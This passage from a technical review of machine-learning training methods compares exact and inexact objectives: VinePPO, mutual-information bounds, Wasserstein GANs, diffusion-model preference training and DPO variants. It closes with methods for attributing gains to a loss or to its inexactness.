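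*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2024) replaces the value network with sampling. At each step of a solution, the current policy samples K continuations, and the share that reach the right answer becomes the value estimate. If three of nine continuations succeed from before a step and six of nine succeed from after it, the step's estimated advantage is 1/3. This estimate is unbiased for any K, and a larger K makes it less noisy.

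Kazemnejad and colleagues kept the other settings they had tuned for PPO and used held-out problems to select every checkpoint. The table shows test accuracy with K = 9 alongside RLOO's. RLOO uses no value network and gives every token in a response the same advantage. GSM8K contains grade-school problems.

| Model and test | RLOO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 36.8% | 42.8% | 46.0% |
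| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 17.3% | 18.1% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 75.3% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 44.5% | 50.1% | 53.4% |

For the smaller model on MATH, accuracy rose from 19.9% with K = 1 to 21.2% with K = 3 and 23.0% with K = 9. Even with a single continuation, which can only give a value of 0 or 1, accuracy was higher than the 18.1% reached with the value network.

To see what was wrong with the network, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the true value of each partial solution from 256 continuations. The network often gave high values to hopeless partial solutions and low values to promising ones. For most of training, it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

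The extra sampling made each training iteration up to five times slower for the smaller model and twice as slow for the larger. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time on the smaller model and two-thirds on the larger. It also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy, and did better within a limited KL budget. If the value network's errors had been regularizing the policy, PPO should have done better in those two comparisons.

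RLOO's leave-one-out baseline doesn't bias the policy gradient, yet RLOO did worse than PPO with a biased value network in all four settings. Removing bias isn't enough, because an unbiased estimate can still provide too little information about which steps mattered.

### Does a correct reward explain the difference?

In both cases, the reward came from checking answers, which leaves less misspecification than a learned reward does, so there was less for an error in the gradient to offset. That may be why the more exact methods did better here, while stopping short of full optimization helped with flawed reward models. This is an inference, since none of these experiments varied the quality of the reward while comparing estimators.

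However, EXO and carefully tuned PPO also did well with learned rewards, by following the KL-regularized objective more closely than DPO does. In *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to control the sentiment of generated text, a task without answers to check. An unbiased, lower-variance estimate of the KL gradient made training more stable there too, although this doesn't show that people would prefer the resulting text.

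The science test results also fit the inference poorly. A reward for correct mathematics doesn't measure skill in biology, so the gap between objective and target should be wider on the science tests, yet Qwen gained more from the correct gradient there than on mathematics.

Even with a correct reward, the objective as a whole can be wrong. When accuracy rises as β falls, the KL penalty is pulling the policy away from the target, so an error that weakens the penalty could help. Using K1 in the loss removes the penalty on average and could have outperformed the unbiased gradient for that reason, but the noise it added often made training unstable.

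## Mutual information and Wasserstein distance: looser estimates that give better models

More exact training mostly worked better for the KL penalty, but two methods from outside language modeling seem to show the opposite. Researchers justified one as maximizing mutual information and the other as minimizing the Wasserstein distance. Both methods estimate these quantities badly, and better estimates have sometimes produced worse models.

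### Contrastive learning and its bound

Contrastive learning trains an encoder without labels. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation. The method takes two views of each image, such as two crops, and trains the encoder so that views of the same image are easy to pair up. Engineers then use the representation for other tasks, such as recognizing objects.

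The usual justification was that a good representation keeps as much information as possible. The *mutual information* between two variables is

I(X; Y) = E[log p(x, y)/(p(x)p(y))],

which is zero if they are independent and grows as each reveals more about the other. Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018), in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, trained encoders to maximize the mutual information between their input and output. They also found that building knowledge about the layout of images into the objective could make representations much more useful, an early sign that the amount of information was not all that mattered.

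Mutual information is very hard to compute for images, so most methods maximize a lower bound on it. A popular one, InfoNCE, uses K pairs of views and a *critic* f that scores how well two views fit together:

E[log( e^(f(x_i, y_i)) / ((1/K) Σ_j e^(f(x_i, y_j))) )].

For each x_i, the critic has to pick the true partner from K candidates. The partner's share of the sum is at most 1, so the estimate can't exceed log K, which is 5.55 nats for K = 256. If two views shared 20 nats of information, the estimate could reach that value only with about 485 million pairs.

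### Equal information, unequal usefulness

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested the justification on images of handwritten digits in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*. The two views were the top and bottom halves of a digit, and they measured how well a linear classifier could recognize the digit from the representation of the top half. A linear classifier on the raw pixels classified about 85% of the digits correctly.

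The first experiments used encoders that are invertible by design, so the input can always be recovered from the output. Such an encoder only relabels its inputs, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. The change of variables divides p(x, y) and p(x)p(y) by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. Every invertible encoder therefore maximizes the true mutual information, whose gradient is zero everywhere. Yet training on InfoNCE, or on another lower bound called NWJ, raised the classifier's accuracy above what it achieved on raw pixels.

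They also trained an invertible encoder to make the classifier's task as hard as possible, and accuracy fell well below 85%. (Compressing the images into PNG files would probably have a similar effect, since the files keep all the information but scramble it.) The exact objective can't distinguish the good encoder from the bad one, just as it couldn't distinguish policies under a coin-flip reward, so the improvement must come from how the bounds approximate it.

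In another experiment, Tschannen and colleagues used a network that could discard information. They added the same random noise to both halves of each image, so the noise was part of the information the halves shared. At first the network nearly copied its input, and an exact copy preserves all the information. During training, the network became steadily harder to invert, while the mutual information estimate and the accuracy both rose. It apparently moved away from the maximum of the true mutual information by suppressing noise that was useless for recognizing digits.

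### Why a simple critic can help

A more flexible critic can only tighten the bound, but it can make the representation worse. The classifier barely did better than on raw pixels when the critic was a small neural network, but it did clearly better under both bounds when the critic was bilinear, f(x, y) = xᵀWy.

Only the NWJ results directly show a looser bound giving a better representation, since the bilinear critic reached a lower NWJ value than the neural one. InfoNCE was close to its ceiling with every critic. Looseness itself doesn't seem to help. With invertible encoders, the true value was fixed and the estimate rose toward it, so the bound became tighter as the representation improved.

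A more likely explanation is that the critic's flexibility affects what the encoder has to learn. A flexible critic can match views even if the representation is tangled, so training does little to change the encoder. A bilinear critic can match them only if the encoder gives the representation a simple structure, which also suits a linear classifier.

The encoder's design matters too. Tschannen and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a plain, non-convolutional one to the same value of each bound, and the convolutional network's representations were clearly better. Both designs reached about 94% accuracy when trained with ordinary labels, so capacity alone doesn't explain the difference.

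They suggest that InfoNCE works as *metric learning*, which trains an encoder to put related items closer together than unrelated ones. Rearranging the formula gives

log K − E[log(1 + Σ_(j≠i) e^(f(x_i, y_j) − f(x_i, y_i)))].

When both views share an encoder and the critic is an inner product, InfoNCE is a known metric-learning loss with its sign reversed, plus a constant. On this reading, the simple critic is a deliberate measure of similarity. The reading also fits the fact that some researchers get better results by choosing unmatched examples that are hard to tell apart, such as speech clips from the same speaker. The information view has trouble with this practice because such examples aren't independent samples, so InfoNCE is no longer a lower bound on the mutual information.

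### Replies about InfoNCE

Aitchison and Ganev (2021), in *InfoNCE is a Variational Autoencoder*, accept the criticism and propose a different objective. They point out that, with the usual critic, InfoNCE remains a loose bound on mutual information even with infinitely many samples. They prove that, in this limit, InfoNCE equals, up to a constant, the log-probability of the data under a particular probabilistic model. The model includes a prior, an assumption about how the representations of related inputs depend on each other. Choosing the best-fitting prior instead gives the mutual information.

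The critic's restriction thus becomes an explicit assumption in an exact objective. Aitchison and Ganev's account also led to a new method, a version of InfoNCE with a prior suited to the problem, which succeeded in a toy problem where the usual objective failed completely. The account therefore does more than reproduce InfoNCE, although one could object that they chose the original prior for that purpose, much as a penalty can reproduce the choices of beam search.

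*A Probabilistic Model behind Self-Supervised Learning* (Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen, 2024) starts from a model in which related images share content, such as the object, and differ in style, such as the object's position or color. Fitting this model requires reconstructing the images. Contrastive methods instead spread the representations apart. According to Bizeul and colleagues, mutual information arises from this substitution, which they predict will also destroy information about style.

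They tested this by fitting the full model, including reconstruction. As expected, it predicted hair color in photographs of faces better than contrastive methods did. It also beat SimCLR, a standard method based on InfoNCE, at recognizing clothing, by 82.1% to 74.9%. However, an ordinary autoencoder that doesn't use related images reached 80.2%, so most of that lead doesn't depend on the new model. On the harder CIFAR-10 images, SimCLR did better, by 67.4% to 51.8%.

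Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025) defend the information view in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*. They start from another lower bound on mutual information, with one term that pulls matching views together and a second that pushes others apart. Without the second term, the encoder gave nearly the same representation to every image. Some popular methods lack such a term but include an extra *predictor* network, and adding a predictor also prevented this collapse. Sabby and colleagues conclude that predictors stand in for the missing part of an information bound.

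Their experiment shows that something must keep representations apart, but the metric-learning account and the model by Bizeul and colleagues also imply this. Their bound is also very loose. For stability, they restrict the critic to cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, so the estimate can't exceed 2 nats. Among methods that update two encoders in turn, theirs had the highest estimated mutual information but reached only 88.6% on CIFAR-10, against 91.3% for the established method BYOL. They concede that maximizing mutual information isn't enough for the best performance.

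### Wasserstein GANs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a critic learns to tell them from real ones. The Wasserstein GAN takes its name from the *Wasserstein distance*, the least average distance one has to move the generated images to turn them into the real ones. An equivalent formula is

max_f E[f(real)] − E[f(generated)],

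where f can't change faster than its input does (the *Lipschitz* condition). The critic plays the part of f. In the best-known version, WGAN-GP, a penalty on the critic's gradient roughly enforces the condition, and the critic typically gets at most ten updates for each update of the generator.

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, measured how closely the critic estimates the Wasserstein distance. They used a linear program to compute the exact distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 images, which was 41.21. After 300,000 updates, the critic's estimate was still only about a tenth of that. In a two-dimensional problem, where sample size hardly matters, the true distance was 6.9 times the critic's estimate at the end of training.

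They then compared WGAN-GP with a 2019 method from Mallasto and colleagues that estimates the distance between two small batches of images very accurately. The 2019 method produced blurry faces, while WGAN-GP produced realistic ones despite its poor estimates. WGAN-GP's loss didn't fall as its images improved.

### Three reasons for the blur

The first reason is sample size. The error in a distance estimated from n samples shrinks like n^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. For common image sets, d may be around 20. Stanczuk and colleagues drew two samples from the same 20-dimensional normal distribution, so the true distance was zero. By extrapolation, getting the estimate down to 0.1 would take over 10²⁰ samples, and getting it down to 0.01 would take over 10⁴⁰.

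A second problem is that the distance between batches can be smallest for bad images. Suppose real images have 100 pixels, each −1 or 1 at random. A gray image, with every pixel at 0, is at distance 10 from every real image. Two real images differ by 2 in about 50 pixels, so they are about 14.1 apart. With one image per batch, a generator that always produces gray therefore gets a better score than one that produces real images. Larger batches allow closer matches, but they help little in high dimensions.

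The same thing happened with photographs of faces. The average distance from a batch of real faces was 47.9 for copies of the average face and 39.4 for cluster centers, which are blurry averages of similar faces. Other real faces were farther away than either. Stanczuk and colleagues also proved that, among all distributions on k points, one on suitable cluster centers is closest to the data set. The proof compares k points with the whole data set, so it doesn't fully cover training, which compares one batch with another.

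The third reason is an objective gap. The Wasserstein distance here depends on pixel-by-pixel differences, which match human judgment poorly. Stanczuk and colleagues give examples in which a slightly altered photograph is further from the original than a photograph of something else.

Stanczuk and colleagues tried to isolate the third reason by removing the other causes of error. A smoothed version of the distance needs far fewer samples, about 500 in the 20-dimensional problem, but the images stayed blurry. They were also blurry when an algorithm computed the smoothed distance between batches without a critic. So neither the sample size nor the critic's errors alone can explain the blur. But heavy smoothing also changes the objective, and light smoothing doesn't fix the batch problem. A cleaner test would replace pixel differences with a measure closer to human perception, which they leave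 to future work.

### Credit for the restricted critic

The title of Stanczuk and colleagues' paper attributes the success of Wasserstein GANs to their failure to approximate the Wasserstein distance, but a bad estimate can't be enough, because most bad estimates would be useless. One of two more specific, earlier explanations they endorse is that limiting how fast the critic's output can change with its input stabilizes training for any GAN loss. In their small experiment, such a limit also improved an ordinary GAN, whose loss has no theoretical connection to the Wasserstein distance. An explicit constraint on the critic therefore seems to provide at least part of the benefit, even without the Wasserstein distance that motivated it.

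The other explanation is tuning. A large 2017 study tested 100 random settings for each of several GAN losses on four data sets, and an ordinary GAN with good settings came close to WGAN-GP. As with TRADES in adversarial training, some of the gains attributed to the loss in the original comparison may have come from other choices.

The critic's design probably matters as well. When Stanczuk and colleagues trained on accurate distances, convolutional and fully connected networks gave similar results. A learned convolutional critic can add a bias toward local image structure, which an exact pixelwise distance doesn't account for.

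### Noisy bounds in preference training

A related problem arises in aligning diffusion language models. They start from a fully masked response and fill in several tokens at a time, so computing a response's exact probability would require summing over all the ways of filling it in. Training instead uses the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO), which is estimated by masking a random share of the response and measuring how well the model predicts the missing tokens. The ELBO may lie below the true log-probability, and an estimate from a few masked copies is also noisy.

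In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used ELBOs in DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model on 350,000 preference pairs. They consider the gap between the ELBO and the true value negligible for a well-trained model and concentrate on the noise in the ELBO estimates. This noise also biases the DPO loss, because the loss is curved. If the true score difference between two responses is 0, the loss is 0.69. If the estimated difference is 2 or −2 with equal probability, the average loss is 1.13.

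They reduced the noise by using more masked copies and by using the same copies for the policy and the reference, which makes many of the errors cancel. The last three columns of the table are benchmark scores for mathematics, programming and open-ended requests.

| Masked copies | Shared with reference | Variance of score | Variance of gradient | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
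| 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 | No | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

More copies helped on all three. The last row did better than the first on eight of the nine benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues used, even though its score variance is about 50 times as high. The variance of the gradient fits the results better, since it is slightly lower in the last row than in the first. As with the KL estimates, the accuracy of the value doesn't determine the accuracy of the gradient. The slope of the DPO loss never exceeds 1, so even a wildly wrong score has a limited effect on the update.

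Gradient variance doesn't explain why the last row has the highest Arena-Hard score of any setting. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate copies expose the model to more varied data, which could act as implicit regularization, but they didn't test this.

### Upper and lower bounds in reward training

Reinforcement learning also has to make bad responses less likely, and lowering the ELBO doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a response has a log-probability of −10 and an ELBO of −12. Raising the ELBO to −9 forces the log-probability up to at least −9, but lowering the ELBO to −15 might leave the log-probability at −10. *Sandwiched Policy Gradient*, or *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025), therefore raises the lower bound for responses with a positive advantage and lowers an upper bound for the rest. If the upper bound falls from −8 to −11, the log-probability must fall to −11 or less.

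The experiments compared several treatments of the penalized responses and kept the lower bound for the rewarded ones. The Countdown task is to write an arithmetic expression that equals a given number.

| Penalized responses | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 77.4% | 32.7% | 45.5% | 68.8% |
| Lower bound | 80.9% | 37.4% | 67.1% | 82.4% |
| Upper bound | 81.6% | 36.7% | 69.3% | 86.1% |
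| Equal blend of both | 83.1% | 38.4% | 69.9% | 90.0% |

Even using the lower bound, which provides no guarantee here, worked much better than ignoring bad responses. Blending the two bounds worked best on all four tasks, although the blend isn't necessarily an upper or lower bound itself. Wang and colleagues proved that the right blend has a less noisy gradient than either bound alone. The blend may also be closer to the true log-probability, so its success doesn't show that a loose estimate is better.

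A setting β controls how tight the upper bound is, and 1 is the tightest valid value. With the upper bound alone, the results were:

| β | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 81.3% | 35.7% | 66.4% | 86.1% |
| 1.5 | 81.6% | 36.7% | 66.8% | 37.7% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 35.8% | 69.3% | 29.3% |

A tight bound was essential for Sudoku but made little difference on the first two tasks. On Countdown, the loosest valid bound beat the tighter ones, and β = 0.5, which no longer gives a valid upper bound, did better still at 71.5%. But β also determines how strongly the penalty concentrates on tokens the model is confident about, so these runs don't isolate the effect of tightness.

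Another test compared two estimates of the upper bound. The standard one is biased because it takes the logarithm of an average over only two masked copies. Replacing log x with x − 1 removes the bias but loosens the bound. At β = 1, this lowered accuracy from 66.4% to 57.9% on Countdown and from 35.7% to 34.7% on MATH-500. Most of the other differences outside Sudoku are small, and Wang and colleagues chose β and the checkpoints by test accuracy, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

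A valid bound can still train a poor model. Adding a constant to the rewards so that none is negative makes the lower bound valid for every response. With exact probabilities, this would change only the noise in the policy gradient. Two versions of this approach reached 25.4% and 31.6% accuracy on Countdown, compared with 67.1% from using the lower bound in both directions. Wang and colleagues point out that making bad responses less likely keeps the policy varied and helps it explore, and training with shifted rewards removes that pressure.

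## Comparing the cases: how to tell whether the loss or the inexactness did the work

In most of the nine cases, a rough solution did at least as well as a more exact one. But the evidence varies in quality, because researchers could compute the exact version in some cases and could only approximate it more closely in others.

| Case | Exact version | Inexact version | What the inexactness favored | Did anyone run the exact version? | Did an explicit regularizer match the gain? |
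|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Most probable translation | Beam search | Translations of normal length | Yes | Nearly, with length normalization |
| Learned reward | Highest proxy reward | Early stopping, few samples | Answers close to the starting policy | No, only runs past the peak | Yes in one study; in another the penalty added to early stopping |
| Weak-to-strong training | A copy of the teacher | Early stopping | Patterns learned before the teacher's mistakes | Only in simple models | General penalties did not; a confidence term helped more |
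| DPO | Minimizer of the loss | Part of one epoch | Policies close to the reference | Only in small examples | Partly |
| Adversarial training | Full fit to the worst-case images | Early stopping | A looser fit to the training images | Nearly, but with an approximate inner search | No; weight averaging came closest |
| Random rewards | Any policy at all | GRPO's noisy, clipped updates | Habits the model already had | Not meaningful, since every policy is optimal | Untested; a better prompt gave a similar gain |
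| Reward models | Training on the gold reward | Training on a less accurate reward | Faster early progress | Yes, but not until it leveled off | Rescaling is the relevant control, with mixed results |
| KL penalty | Correct gradient | K3 in the loss | Policies that keep the reference's answers | Yes, on average over samples | There was usually no gain to match |
| Mutual information and Wasserstein distance | The true quantity | Loose bounds, restricted critics | Simple representations, stable training | Yes, in special cases | Partly, by limiting the critic |

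### What the inexactness was doing

In three of the cases, the main problem is a wrong objective. Beam search makes up for a translation model that overrates short outputs, and early stopping limits the damage from a reward model's mistakes. Weak-to-strong training is the third, because more labels from the same teacher wouldn't remove the teacher's systematic mistakes.

Limited or noisy data is the larger problem in both DPO and adversarial training, although more labels on the same responses wouldn't stop DPO from favoring responses outside the data. The evidence is clearer for adversarial training. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that robust overfitting disappeared when training included 500,000 extra images labeled by a classifier. Rice and colleagues had seen a noisier improvement from the same kind of data. Extra data should not have had this effect if the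 objective had been the main problem.

Less accurate reward models can speed up training by scoring good and bad answers further apart. The gains from random rewards remain in dispute, as do the reasons why loose estimates of mutual information and poor estimates of the Wasserstein distance can produce good models. The biased KL gradient differs from these cases because it mostly made the models worse.

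### A new loss changes the training run

Replacing one loss with another changes more than the objective. The new loss may have larger or smaller gradients, which changes the size of each update. The policy then ends up closer to the reference or further from it after the same number of steps, and its best stopping point moves. A gain at one setting could come from any of these changes, so it doesn't show that the argument for the loss is right.

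DPO and IPO show how large the change can be. Both losses depend on h, the policy's shift from the losing response toward the winning one. At the start of training h is zero, and the slope of the loss with respect to h is −β/2 for DPO and −1/β for IPO. With β = 0.1, these slopes are −0.05 and −10, so under plain gradient descent at the same learning rate, IPO's first update would be 200 times as large as DPO's. Lowering β makes DPO's first update smaller and IPO's larger.

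Kruzhilov (2026) measured this effect for DPO alone in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. A smaller β is supposed to let the policy move further from the reference, but it also shrinks the updates. In one set of runs, the size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. The final KL divergence rose from 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at much smaller values of β the policy hardly moved.

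A simple model explains the peak. The slope of the DPO loss has size βσ(−βh). Suppose training on a pair effectively ends when this falls below a threshold τ. The final shift is then

h = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1),

provided β is more than twice τ. Otherwise, the slope is too small from the start. With τ = 0.0006, close to Kruzhilov's estimate, the formula gives no movement at β = 0.001, a shift of about 424 at 0.002, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. A researcher who compared only the first two values would conclude that raising β loosens the constraint on the policy, and one who compared only the last two would conclude the opposite.

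You can't see the difference in the loss value, because the loss depends only on the product βh. A policy with half the β and twice the shift has the same loss. Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and another with β = 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0005. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed about threefold and their win rates differed by about 14 points.

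These runs used plain stochastic gradient descent. Adam, which is more common for language models, hides much of the effect except when β is very small. Dividing the loss by β also removes β's direct effect on update size without changing the minimizer. With adjusted learning rates, the original and rescaled losses gave similar policies, as they should if only the update size differs.

### PPO against TRPO

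PPO's designers introduced it as a simpler successor to TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), which limits the KL divergence between successive policies. PPO clips probability ratios instead, and researchers widely credited clipping for PPO's better results. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) that the standard PPO code also contained nine other changes that the PPO paper barely described or left out. These included rescaling the rewards, lowering the learning rate over time and initializing the networks differently.

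Engstrom and colleagues used each algorithm, with and without these details, to train simulated robots to move. They trained at least 80 agents for most of the averages below.

| Algorithm | Extra details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
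| PPO without clipping | Yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The usual comparison sets the first row against the fourth, and there PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When both algorithms have the extra details, PPO leads by 242 on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper but trails by 224 on Humanoid. When neither has them, PPO trails by 56 on Walker2d but leads by 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. Adding the details to either algorithm raises its score by between 132 and 557 points.

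Engstrom and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the choice of algorithm doesn't seem to matter much once the implementation details match. When both algorithms use those details, the 95% confidence intervals for PPO and TRPO don't overlap on Walker2d, where PPO scores higher, or on Humanoid, where TRPO does. Clipping also seems to help on Walker2d, since removing it lowered the score by 425 points even after a search for the best combination of the other details. Removing it made no clear difference on Humanoid.

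TRPO's lead on Humanoid may partly reflect extra tuning. The researchers searched for the best combination of details for TRPO and added a schedule for its KL limit, but they ran PPO with its standard combination.

The details also affected how far the policy moved between updates, which clipping was meant to limit. Clipping does nothing on the first update from a batch, because every ratio is still 1, so a large step can carry the policy well past the limits. On Humanoid, the largest ratios regularly exceeded them. The KL divergence between successive policies still stayed small, but it kept rising over training without the extra details and peaked halfway, then fell, with them. Even researchers who directly measure how far the policy moves can therefore credit clipping with the effects of other parts of the program.

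### DPO variants under equal tuning

Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to DPO, often with evidence that the new loss is better. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues compared eight losses under one procedure in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2026). They trained every model on example answers and then on preference pairs, and they tuned β and, with few exceptions, the learning rate separately for each loss.

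Two of the losses, ORPO and ASFT, originally combined both stages and had no β. In its original form, ORPO won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following that corrects for answer length, while DPO won 23.4%. When trained in two separate stages like DPO, ORPO won 24.1%. DPO's apparent advantage therefore came from the training procedure. Adding a tuned β to ASFT had an even larger effect, raising its win rate on a summarization task by 43.4 points.

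The table gives each loss's win rate at its best setting. *Pairwise* losses depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. *Pointwise* losses separately raise the winner's score and lower the loser's.

| Loss | Type | Summaries, 3B model | Instructions, 3B model | Instructions, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% |
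| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% |

Apart from ASFT, the losses were almost indistinguishable on summaries, where each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The differences on instructions were also small for the 3-billion-parameter model, but for the 8-billion-parameter model every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one, by an average of 5.1 points. This was still true when each loss was scored by the average of its three best settings, so lucky settings don't explain the gap.

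A permutation test gives this separation a p-value of 0.014. Only one of the 70 ways to choose four losses from eight picks the best four, so 1/70 is the smallest p-value the test can produce. This p-value would overstate the evidence if the researchers chose the grouping after seeing the results. But the same separation appeared with Mistral 7B on instructions and with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, though not with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

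A more direct test used the same scoring formula in a pairwise loss and a pointwise loss. With a formula from a method called AlphaPO, the larger Qwen model averaged 31.6% on the mathematics tests with the pairwise loss and 29.2% with the pointwise one.

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference to wasted capacity. Adding the same number to both scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, but a pointwise loss can push both scores up or down together. Under ASFT, for example, if the winner's score is 3 and the loser's is 1, the loss falls when both decrease, although their order is already right. A model with limited capacity may use some of it on this adjustment instead of learning harder comparisons. Experiments with tiny networks support this explanation, since the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses appeared only when the average score in the data differed between prompts,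 and it vanished once the networks had more than four hidden units.

The tuning was not perfectly equal, since SimPO, for instance, was tried with only one learning rate on the 8-billion-parameter model. The results still support the claim that whether a loss is pairwise can matter, but that differences among the four pairwise losses are small once each has a suitable β and learning rate. This claim is narrower than those in most papers on new losses.

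### Solving the objective more exactly

If a loss works because its optimum is good, getting closer to the optimum should improve quality. If quality falls instead, the inexactness produced at least part of the gain. Exact decoding provided this test for translation and showed that beam search's quality depended on its search errors.

More computation doesn't always bring a solver much closer to the optimum. When Stahlberg and Byrne widened the beam from 10 to 100, the search took ten times as long but still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences. So the comparison has to include the value of the objective. When nobody can compute the optimum for a language model, a small problem with a known solution can at least show what minimizing the loss produces.

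A fall in quality also needs checking, because a method that seems more exact may have solved the problem less well. For example, replacing noisy gradients with exact ones can leave the model with so few updates that it barely fits its training data.

### Matching KL divergence and the stopping rule

To tell whether a new loss gives a better policy or just a different stopping point, the comparison should use the same rule to choose a checkpoint for both losses and cover several KL divergences from the reference policy. An advantage that disappears at equal KL came from how far the policy moved. In adversarial training, most of the gain attributed to TRADES disappeared once the stopping points matched.

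Comparing two losses at a single KL distance isn't enough, because their ranking could easily change between a small KL and a large one. For instance, the length penalty that Rafailov and colleagues tried changed the trade-off between KL and win rate and may have made overoptimization worse.

KL is also an imperfect scale for comparing methods, as the comparison of PPO with best-of-n showed. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise its KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior a lot. Matching KL is therefore most informative when the two losses share an optimizer.

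### Replacing the inexactness with a penalty

If an inexact solver helps by regularizing, a more exact solver with the right penalty should do equally well. Adding the same penalty to the inexact solver should change little, because its inexactness already has the same effect. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tests both predictions.

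Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. Many researchers believed the resulting noise was essential to the success of neural networks. Geiping and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 using either small batches or all 50,000 training images in every update.

| Training | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small batches | 117,000 | 95.70% |
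| Full batch | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Full batch, longer, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and larger learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |
| Small batches, with the gradient penalty | 117,000 | 95.81% |

The penalty came from theory. With a finite step size s, small-batch training behaves approximately like gradient descent on

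L(θ) + (s/4) × the average of ‖∇L_B(θ)‖² over the batches B,

where L is the ordinary loss and L_B the loss on one batch. The added term favors models for which no batch calls for a large update. Ackermann and colleagues used a similar penalty to reduce the exploitation of reward models.

Most of the original 20-point gap had little to do with regularization. The full-batch run had made only 300 updates, and training it longer with gradient clipping, which limits the size of each step, recovered about 18 points. Its training loss was then similar to the small-batch run's, but its error rate was still about 6% instead of 4%. Adding the penalty and a larger learning rate, which helped only with the penalty, closed the rest of the gap. The same penalty made no significant difference to small-batch training, as one would expect if the noise was already regularizing it.

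Noise in itself wasn't beneficial. Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradient reduced accuracy to 61.4% in one version and raised it only to 79.3% in another. Geiping and colleagues also reached 95.1% with no randomness during training, by using a fixed set of ten altered copies of every image. These experiments show that gradient noise isn't always necessary, but they don't show that a penalty can always replace it, because they cover only image classifiers on a small data set.

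Meister and colleagues found that exact search with an added penalty translated about as well as beam search, but this match explains little if the penalty only restates the choices beam search already makes.

A failed match, like the one in adversarial training, is weaker evidence than a successful one because the researchers may have tried the wrong penalty. If they suspect that limited data are the cause, adding data is a more direct test.

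### Training on a signal without information

A control run can replace the labels or rewards with random ones and keep everything else the same. In preference training, a coin flip would choose the winner of each pair. Any improvement then has to come from the algorithm, the model's existing tendencies or the way researchers measure quality. Because random rewards helped some models much more than others, the control has to use the same model as the original experiment.

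If the score doesn't improve under random labels, the gain depends on the information in the real labels, though the new loss may not use that information in the way its designers say. If the score does improve, subtracting the random run's gain from the real run's gives only a rough estimate of what the real labels contributed, because the two effects may not add.

### Plotting the objective against the target

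Researchers can save checkpoints during training and plot a direct measure of the target against the objective's value. If the target keeps improving as the objective improves, the objective is a good guide over that range. If the target peaks and then declines, the peak shows where further optimization becomes harmful. If there is no pattern, the loss value can't explain the differences in quality, as with DPO's training loss and its win rate.

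DPO's loss depends on βh, so a plot of the loss that mixes values of β can hide a relationship or create a false one. Plotting h itself, or the loss rescaled as Kruzhilov suggests, avoids this. Mixing model sizes can also mislead, as it did for IPO.

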